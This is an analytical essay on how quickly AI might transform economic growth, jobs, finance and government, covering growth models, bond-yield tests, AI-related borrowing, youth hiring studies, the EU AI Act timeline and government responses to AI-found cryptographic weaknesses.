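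At the historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without acceleration. At the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income only means that the equations no longer describe an economy by that date, but growth would be enormous well before then.

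Whether machines eventually do every task makes little difference in the first 75 years of Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation. The paths look the same over that period for full automation, a case in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and a case in between.

The strength of the loop decides how the story ends. If it is below one, long-run growth settles at

strength × population growth / (1 − strength)

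and if it is above one, growth explodes. The slow simulation has a strength of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, so growth eventually settles at 19% a year. That would be extraordinary, but the simulated economy takes so long to get there that growth in 2075 is still 2.5%. A strength of 0.90 would mean 9% a year in the long run, and a strength of one would remove the ceiling. Since the automation rate helps to determine the strength, any error in ChatGPT's estimates carries over into the forecast. The fast simulation has a strength of about two. It also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice what the American economy achieves, so it describes a country that has already left its old path.

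Jones and Tonetti's estimates have changed from draft to draft. In January, they attributed "essentially all" TFP growth since 1950 to automation. In a February talk, they attributed about half to it, according to Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*. By March the figure was 87%. They also began the year with σ at 0.5 and have lowered it twice. The investor Peter McCluskey gives the latest value as 0.2 in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Jones showed newer simulations in a talk on 1 May.

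| Version (2026) | σ | Slow simulation: income in 2060, above trend | Fast simulation: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 19% | no such simulation |
| March | 0.3 | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | 0.2 | 15% | 13.0% |

The slow forecast has barely changed, since an extra 13% or 19% is hard to notice when spread over forty years. The choice between the two simulations matters far more than any of the revisions, and data from before 2023 can't settle it.

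Harm could arrive faster than the benefits. Jones notes that breaking one link can stop a whole chain, so someone who used a powerful AI to hack the financial system could do great damage long before AI had made the economy much richer. Unlike any gain in the simulations, a failure of the payment system would also affect shops, hospitals and government offices on the same day.

### Would AI break the historical pattern?

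Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model is a reasonable account of past growth but sees nothing in it specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes to the model, most of which would make growth faster.

One change to the model would be to let inventors focus on bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve all machines at the same rate, but real companies choose what to work on, and the reward for fixing a bottleneck grows as everything else gets cheaper. In the economy with two equal halves and a σ of 0.5, doubling the productivity of the human half initially raises output by 33%. Once the automated half is ten times as productive, the same doubling raises output by 83%, and the human half receives 91% of all spending. But a large reward doesn't make a task easy to automate.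 Health care and education have been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades, and inventors have still automated very little nursing or teaching.

Coey would also add digital workers as a third input beside people and machines. An ordinary machine does the task it was designed for, whereas a digital worker could take on any job that a person does at a computer, and a firm could have more of them by paying for more computing. Slow-growing human labour would then no longer hold back office work, software or much of research. This would be a large change to the model, and progress in AI agents since March makes it more plausible. But digital workers can't lift a patient or pour concrete, so the result for the whole economy is still the one in the table above, where the work behind about half of all costs becomes free and the rest stays as scarce as before.

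People might also do the remaining tasks together with AI. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a worker or a machine does the whole of each task. But an electrician with an AI assistant might find faults in half the time, which would speed up a human task without automating it.

Coey's deepest objection is that AI may change the numbers the model takes from history. It could help scientists find and combine earlier work and make fewer false starts, which would raise both exponents in the idea equation. McCluskey similarly objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much general-purpose work. σ may not be constant either. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models automation by computer vision, where a firm pays a large fixed cost to train a system and then a small cost for each use. In its model, the elasticity between labour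 and AI starts above one and falls below it as automation spreads. Large firms can spread the fixed cost over more work, so the 23% of firms projected to automate by 2035 employ 60% of workers.

Bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth in every model. Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and colleagues describe an economy in which inventions in one field help research in others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result as showing that growth can still become explosive if automation spreads through tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree, since growth also becomes explosive in their own fast simulation. The dispute is about how fast automation will spread, which can't be derived from an equation.

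Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth over the next few years are mostly low. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of the data he chose, estimate 0.7. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

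### Computing's share of the economy

Quiggin focuses on demand. When computing gets cheaper, people use more of it, but how much they spend on it depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

He calls this a knife-edge, as the recent fall in AI prices illustrates. If the cost of running a model of a given ability kept falling tenfold a year for five years, spending on such computing would grow tenfold with an elasticity of 1.2, but fall to a tenth of its starting level with an elasticity of 0.8. In the second case, Quiggin expects investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres, even though people would be using far more AI than before.

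He thinks the elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. But Jones and Tonetti report that payments for the use of computers rose to 4.3% of income in American private business during the dot-com boom and have since fallen to 3.0%. They take this decline as evidence that σ is below one.

The two views can be reconciled by accounting for new uses of computers. Suppose the price of computing fell a hundredfold over those years. If σ were 0.3 and firms had used computers only for existing tasks, computing's share would have dropped from 4.3% to less than 0.2%. The share actually fell by less than a third, presumably because firms kept finding new tasks for computers. Demand for computing as a whole can therefore have an elasticity of about 0.9 even if each existing task gains little from more computing. AI's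 share of the economy will depend on how quickly people find new uses for it, which so far have been mostly in software, research and office work.

Quiggin's 2005 essay, which he republished in November 2026, gives a good example of uneven progress. His copy of Kurzweil's book on the singularity took six weeks to arrive by post from the United States, about as long as delivery by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. He could have downloaded many other books in minutes. He also noted that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier.

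### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus tested whether national statistics showed signs that computing was about to dominate economic growth. He reasoned that this would require either consumers to shift their spending towards information goods, or firms to be able to replace labour with information capital so easily that capital accumulated and growth kept rising. Most of his tests did not indicate that a singularity was approaching. When he extrapolated the trends that did, it was still about a century away.

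| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's verdict | Evidence to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information goods take a growing share of spending | No | No, if computers' share of income is a fair guide: 4.3% around 2000, 3.0% now |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No: TFP grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Yes: 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Unclear: investment is booming in computers and falling in most buildings |
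| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes | Probably yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | No clear sign |

Productivity is the most direct test. The total factor productivity (TFP) figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*. A stricter measure from the San Francisco Fed removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that TFP grew by 0.07% on that measure in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Output per hour grew slightly faster in the decade after 1995, so even the higher figure is within the range of the computer age.

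The gap between output per hour and TFP may be an early sign of larger productivity gains. Fortune (2026) notes that output per hour also began to pull ahead of TFP in about 1996, several years before the full benefits of the internet appeared in the data. The hidden investment that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described would produce the same pattern now.

Investment gives the strongest evidence for a change. The Dangerous Economist (2026) quotes press figures showing that in the first quarter of 2026 American investment rose by 43% in tech equipment, 23% in software and 22% in data-centre buildings, but fell in housing, offices, factories and vehicles. Computer spending accounted for 1.7 percentage points of the economy's 2% growth, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports. Most of the growth therefore still came from the rest of the economy, which grew at an ordinary pace. Capital's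 rising share of income is harder to interpret, because that share also rises when firms gain the power to charge higher prices.

Wages can't yet have started growing rapidly across the economy. Hourly pay, measured against the prices of what firms sell, can grow faster than output per hour only if labour's share of income rises, and that share has fallen since 2000.

The tests would detect a gradual approach to a singularity better than a sudden one. If AI began to speed up its own development in 2027, the national accounts for 2026 would show little sign of it. The test results do count against the idea that the whole economy has already begun to change, which Altman's remark about being in the singularity might suggest. GDP would also miss some of the benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that the decades of extra healthy life that AI research might make possible could matter more to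 people than faster growth.

### Robots, power and buildings

Nearly all the slow forecasts assume that physical and personal work will stay human for a long time. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects AI to be more productive than humans by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He thinks robots already have software that can learn in roughly the way people do, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training. He therefore expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that σ will no longer matter much if the remaining weak links are not human labour.

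Jones uses the self-driving car as a counterexample. Several cars finished a 132-mile desert race without drivers in 2005, yet more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. Slow progress in software caused much of that delay, but software has improved much faster recently. The example is therefore better evidence of how serious mistakes are on public roads than of how long warehouse robots would take to come into use.

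Even a perfect robot has to be manufactured in large numbers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.3 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2023, 10% more than a year earlier. One robot for every ten of the world's 3.6 billion workers would be 360 million. Reaching that number would take about 46 years at 10% growth a year, or a little over six if the number of robots doubled every year. American car production is a useful precedent because cars were also a complicated new machine that many people wanted. Production rose from about 4,000 cars in 1900 to 1.9 million in 1920, doubling roughly every two and a quarter years. At that pace, the number of robots would reach 360 million in about 14 years.

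Robots could shorten this by building robot factories, but they would need sites, metals and electricity. McCluskey himself expects energy to be one of the main limits after 2030, and AI doesn't create land or ores. Construction has a particularly poor productivity record. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of millions. Georgia's two newest nuclear reactors each took about ten years to build.

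Some of these delays come from people's choices and could be much shorter. Engineers built most of Britain's national grid in about four years, without computers. A government that wanted power stations for AI badly enough could speed up permits, land purchases and grid connections, though concrete would still need weeks to reach full strength.

On these figures, office work and physical work would change at quite different times. Offices can start using AI over the internet as soon as it is good enough. If McCluskey is right that capable robots arrive around 2030, and their number then grows as fast as the number of cars did in America, there would be one robot for every ten workers in about 2044.

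## Jobs and finance: which markets move early and which move late

An investor who expects robots to be common in 2044 can buy shares in a robot-maker today. Share prices depend on the profits people expect, so they can change within minutes of the news. Suppose a company will pay $1 a share next year and investors expect that payment to grow by 3% a year forever. If they want a return of 7%, the share is worth $25, which is next year's payment divided by the gap between the return and the growth rate. If a product launch persuades them that payments will grow by 4% a year, the share is immediately worth about $33, before the company has hired or fired anyone.

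Jobs change only as firms reorganise, and dismissing people involves notice periods and redundancy pay. The cheapest first step is to leave vacancies unfilled, so hiring usually changes before the number of employees does. Pay tends to change even later, because employers dislike cutting wages. Finance can therefore start to change years before employment. It can also reverse, as it did in the 1840s when British railway shares rose and then fell.

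### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose reading investors' expectations from real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save and some reason to borrow, so anyone who wants their savings has to offer a higher rate. Even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI, should respond, as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out. The standard formula is

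r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate of people's consumption, and ρ (rho) is their impatience, the return they want just for waiting. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much satisfaction from another dollar.

The formula comes from the choice between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. If c is this year's consumption, another dollar is worth c^(−γ) to the lender now. Next year consumption will be c · e^g and the lender will get back e^r dollars, but impatience shrinks their value by a factor of e^(−ρ). People adjust their saving until the two options are equally good:

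c^(−γ) = e^(−ρ) · e^r · (c · e^g)^(−γ)

The c^(−γ) cancels, and taking logarithms leaves r = ρ + γg. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

Expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates. Lenders can spend their returns only if the world survives, so they want a rate that is higher by roughly the annual chance that AI kills everyone. A 3% chance adds about three percentage points. Hope and fear about AI both raise interest rates, which makes rates easier to interpret than share prices. AI could make a company's products more valuable or replace them, and a government might nationalise its profits, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes.

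The eight-point figure assumes investors are sure that a boom will start at once. Suppose instead that they see only some chance of a boom, and that it would begin after ten years of 2% growth and raise growth to 10% for the next twenty. If the boom doesn't come, growth stays at 2% throughout. With γ at 1, the real rate on a 30-year bond rises as follows.

| Chance of the boom | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
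|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 5.3 |

The rise is less than proportional because the bond's payout is worth most to people if the boom fails and they are still relatively poor, which gives that outcome more influence on the bond's price. A rate only one point above normal could mean that investors see about a one-in-three chance of a boom. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, though they may still consider it a real possibility.

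### What bond yields show

In May 2023 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* treated this as evidence against the early arrival of AI that matches people at nearly all work. In the forum post where they first made their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish said that low rates over 30 to 50 years mean either that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or that investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

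Yields have risen since. In August 2025 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of about 2.65%. By November 2026 nominal government bond yields in several advanced economies were near their highest in two decades, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank attributes the British rise mainly to higher energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher policy rates, and much of the French rise to fiscal and political uncertainty. It adds that investment in AI may be pushing up real rates worldwide, because companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for capital. That could happen even if investors expected only ordinary profits from data centres, so higher yields don't show that people expect a singularity.

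Comparing yields just before and after an AI announcement removes some of these other causes. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this for major model releases in 2023 and 2024, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, whereas news of a coming boom should have raised them. Investors may have expected more from the releases, or they may have become less worried about catastrophe. But the study covered few releases, and other news also moves bond yields over several weeks.

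Some economists doubt the link between growth and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth can bring new goods as well as more of the goods people already have. Someone with three cars gets little from a fourth, but might pay a great deal for a drug that adds twenty healthy years. If AI will bring such drugs, money could be worth more in the future than the formula assumes, and people would have a reason to save for them.

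Expecting a catastrophe may also have less effect than the formula implies. A family that thinks the world could end in 2035 will struggle to borrow against its 2036 income, and it will need its savings if the world doesn't end.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI will redirect wages to whoever controls the AI systems, and that wealthier households will control more of them. Households therefore race to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, accepting lower returns on productive capital in exchange for more control later. In his main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Actual interest rates have not risen like this, so few savers can be acting on such a belief.

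The savers may be wrong. American share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, then fell by about a third in just over a month. Investors can ignore public information about an unfamiliar event until it affects them. A trader who foresees a boom twenty years away also has to hold a losing position for years if others are slow to agree.

### Borrowing for AI

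Shareholders have been more hopeful than bondholders. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported in December 2025 that the Bank had warned that American share valuations resembled those before the dotcom crash, and that valuations of companies focused on AI were "particularly stretched". By July 2026 investors were also borrowing much more to buy shares, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Expectations about AI companies' earnings then swung repeatedly and share prices fell, though in November the Bank still considered them high on some measures.

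High share prices can coexist with moderate real interest rates because investors may expect a few companies to earn enormous profits, partly at the expense of other firms, without expecting the whole economy to boom.

Cloud companies' own profits used to provide most of the money for data centres, but lenders now provide a growing share. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by financially strong companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). If chip-makers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain.

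On 26 November the Bank described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip-maker buys a stake in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. The chip-maker's sales then depend partly on its own investment. The financing is opaque when a separate company borrows from private funds to build a data centre and rents it to a cloud company, because the loans may not appear among the cloud company's debts.

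If AI earns less than investors expect, losses could spread through these links. Cloud companies would cancel chip orders and let data-centre leases lapse. Chip-makers would lose sales while their stakes in AI companies fell in value. Data-centre operators with fewer tenants would struggle to refinance their loans. The private funds, insurers and banks that lent to them would take losses and lend less to everyone, including businesses that have never used AI.

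Borrowed money makes such falls larger. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans, all invested in bonds. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund loses half its own money. To get back to ten dollars of bonds for every dollar of its own, it has to sell $45 million of them, which pushes prices down further for other funds in the same position. Market participants have told the Bank that such selling added to the recent rise in French government yields. But it caused little trouble in other bond markets, and the British financial system has been resilient, so in late 2026 the danger still comes mostly from a possible larger shock.

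The assets behind the loans also wear out quickly. Companies usually expect to replace AI chips within about five or six years, whereas a Victorian railway could carry passengers for another century after its shareholders had lost their money. Data-centre buildings and power connections last longer than chips. After a crash, new owners could buy them cheaply and keep serving customers, much as internet companies used the fibre-optic cables left over from the dotcom boom. So investors can lose heavily on a technology that people use more every year, as in Quiggin's low-elasticity case.

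### Young workers and new hires

The most detailed employment figures come from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

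They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

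The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. The pattern holds when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, but weakens when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the results as early and descriptive, and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

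Researchers at France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris combined official French records of people starting and leaving jobs between January 2019 and March 2026 with a survey of firms' AI use. They used a language model to rate how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work needs. Translators, journalists and business analysts were among the most exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations after November 2022, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The fall in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year.

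Fewer young people left permanent jobs too. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure, hires in the most exposed French occupations are 22% lower than if they had kept pace with the least exposed, and departures are 18% lower. When both fall, the total number of employees need not change much. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

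The Canadian evidence seems to point the other way. In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), separated jobs that AI might take over from those in which it is more likely to help. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025.

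| Country | What the study counts | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employees aged 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France | Permanent hires aged 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France | Departures from permanent jobs, aged 21–29 | −23% | −6% |
| Canada | Hires of young people | Fell | Fell |

The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. The American and French researchers compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs, while Statistics Canada asked whether AI could explain a decline that reached both. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* points out that Canadian employers have also faced trade disputes and weak consumer confidence. A general slump can hide a smaller effect of AI. Nearly 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI told Statistics Canada that it hadn't changed how many people they employed.

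Hiring can also fall sharply while total employment changes little. If a firm with 1,000 staff normally replaces 100 leavers a year with young recruits, a 28% cut in hiring shrinks its staff by 2.8% in the first year but shuts out 28% of the newcomers. The French decline in hiring is therefore compatible with steady total employment. French employment law may also matter, because it makes permanent staff harder to dismiss and gives employers more reason to adjust by hiring less.

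Another set of Canadian figures looks more like the American ones. Researchers at the Bank of Canada compared unemployed people's chances of finding work. According to The Logic, a business news site, the gap between the workers most and least exposed to AI widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, while workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to lose or leave them. The baseline predates ChatGPT by several years, so the pandemic and other changes may account for some of the widening.

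All these studies are limited because they classify occupations by what AI can do or by how people use it in general, and an exposed occupation may include many employers who hardly use it. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect, because the period is short and adoption by firms is still modest. But the figures from all three countries suggest employers are adjusting through hiring and rarely through dismissals. AI probably explains some of the gap between exposed and other jobs, though how much is unknown.

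French firms expect larger changes later. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). They expected bigger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. Lenders, by contrast, have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI.

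### Income in a transformed economy

A completed transformation would change what people live on. If an AI system can do a job for $2 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Workers received about 58% of income in American private business in 2023. If output doubled while their share fell to 29%, they would earn the same total as before, and the owners of capital would get all the growth.

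Most of the recent decline in labour's share in the United States came before generative AI. Labour's share also fell in Britain before wages caught up in the mid-nineteenth century. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. There is therefore a precedent for a fall in labour's share that lasts a generation, but not for a permanent fall to near zero.

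If wages stopped being the main source of income, the ownership of capital would matter far more. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the shares held by households. Governments could spread the income more widely through taxes or by holding shares on the public's behalf. Alaska has paid every eligible resident a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but it is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, far too little to live on. Kuwait comes closer to supporting its citizens without relying on their labour, though most Kuwaitis with jobs receive their share of the oil money as a government salary.

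AI agents could also do much of the buying and selling. A household's agent might compare every insurance policy each night and switch whenever it found a better one, which would hurt insurers that profit from customers who never check. Financial markets already work somewhat like this. Computer programs place most orders on the large stock exchanges, and on 6 May 2010 they helped drive American share prices down about 9% and most of the way back up in one afternoon. The Bank of England warns that AI is linking financial firms more closely, because many depend on the same technologies and suppliers.

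Ordinary commerce has fewer precedents. A company needs to know who is responsible when an agent makes a bad promise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Agents can negotiate in seconds, but banks, shops and courts still have to agree on limits, refunds and proof of permission. Trade by agents will therefore probably grow first where the sums are small and mistakes are easy to reverse.

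People might still earn a good living from work that customers want a person to do. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell have discussed goods that people value partly because of human involvement, such as a live concert or a hand-thrown bowl. Machines can't make these goods more plentiful, so they become scarcer relative to everything else. Suppose a household spends 20% of its budget on them and 80% on automated goods, and the automated goods become ten times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the human goods' share of spending rises to 44%. If it is 1.5, the share falls to 7%, because people switch more readily to the cheaper automated goods.

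People sometimes keep paying for human performers after a machine can replace them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters, and recorded music did not end live concerts. But when sound came to films in the late 1920s, most cinema musicians lost their jobs within a few years, and audiences kept buying tickets.

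## Government: whether law and administration could keep pace

Governments will have to settle many of the open questions about markets, such as who is responsible for an AI agent's promises and how to tax a firm with hardly any employees. AI could also change governments themselves. Officials can use it to answer letters, check tax returns and draft laws. In the longer run, it could change what states depend on. Most are now funded largely by taxes on wages and need officials and soldiers willing to carry out orders. A government might finish one of these changes decades before another.

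### Seven years for one law

The European Union's AI Act is the best available measure of how fast a legislature can write rules for AI. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications. The dates below come mostly from *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

| Date | Step |
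|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement starts |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
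| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and exams apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

The two postponements at the bottom of the table happened because the official technical standards were late. A company can show that it complies with the high-risk rules by following these standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

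In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to move the dates. According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament and then the Council, where national governments vote, approved it in June. The EU published it on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), nine days before the first of the old deadlines. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks that the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the EU has only postponed the problem.

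The Act will have taken just over seven years to go from proposal to full application. Lawmaking took about 39 months. Firms and regulators then had about 37 months to prepare, and the Omnibus added another 12. Even if AI had drafted a perfect text and legislators had passed it in a day, the last rules would have applied more than three years later.

When the Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI's most advanced model was GPT-3. The company released GPT-4 before the EU published the final text, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 before the end of 2026. After three new generations, by OpenAI's own numbering, and many smaller releases, the high-risk rules still don't apply. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) contrasts the slowness of law with METR's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grew about 46-fold while the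 EU was writing the Act.

This comparison makes the law look more outdated than it is. A rule against unfair hiring software applies to GPT-6 as well as it would have to GPT-3. Rules about particular kinds of model become outdated faster, but legislators can add to them. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament wrote one, and it began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The ninth ban applies little more than a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. This is quick by historical standards. Britain's first factory law with paid inspectors came 62 years after Arkwright's mill at Cromford, and the first strong American utility commissions came 25 years after Edison began selling power.

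Until legislators pass new laws, the response to a new technology depends on existing ones. Nagar and Eaves describe a 2024 study in which American social media platforms took down deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because the United States had a specific law for copyright complaints but not for privacy complaints. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make countries' institutions differ more, much as the labour shortage after the Black Death weakened serfdom in western Europe and strengthened it in the east. They think the differences will be greatest if AI advances quickly in a few countries, in which case even the same institution would change at different rates in different places.

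### A warning within days

Governments can act much faster when an agency already has the experts and needs no new law. Two separate sets of discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, tested this in late 2026.

The first concerned lattices, the structures behind several new encryption standards that are meant to withstand quantum computers. On 16 November Anthropic gave a group of cryptographers its results, including a new method of attack. The company published them two weeks later, and the same day the cryptographers released the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They wrote that against today's standards the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The attack matters because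 it means that scaling up these standards would add less security than people had believed. The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards at the highest security level they could support. On 3 December NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

The other discoveries affect encryption already in use, and nobody has published them. On 2 December the NSA, America's code-making and code-breaking agency, and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA issued guidance telling operators of secret government networks to find and remove several older methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

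The public warning came quickly, but the government had known for longer. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly reported them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private talks to the summer. He reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he describes the arrangement as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

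The secrecy probably sped this up, since the agency held no hearings and answered no public comments, but it had drawbacks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the government will not tell the public which encryption is weak. He wants it to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. The request for a pause has a precedent. In the late 1970s the NSA worried about academic papers on cryptography, and in 1981 a panel of scholars recommended that authors voluntarily show their papers to the agency before publication, which is far less than secret review of whole AI models.

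Replacing the encryption will take years. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace the digital signatures that prove who sent a message, and until 2035 to finish the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far fewer old machines, now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The government could recommend a replacement on 2 December only because NIST had asked for candidates in 2016 and spent nearly eight years testing them before publishing its first standards in 2024.

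### A compact before a bill

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 that it had found evidence of AI companies speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. It called the eventual extent of this "highly uncertain". Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

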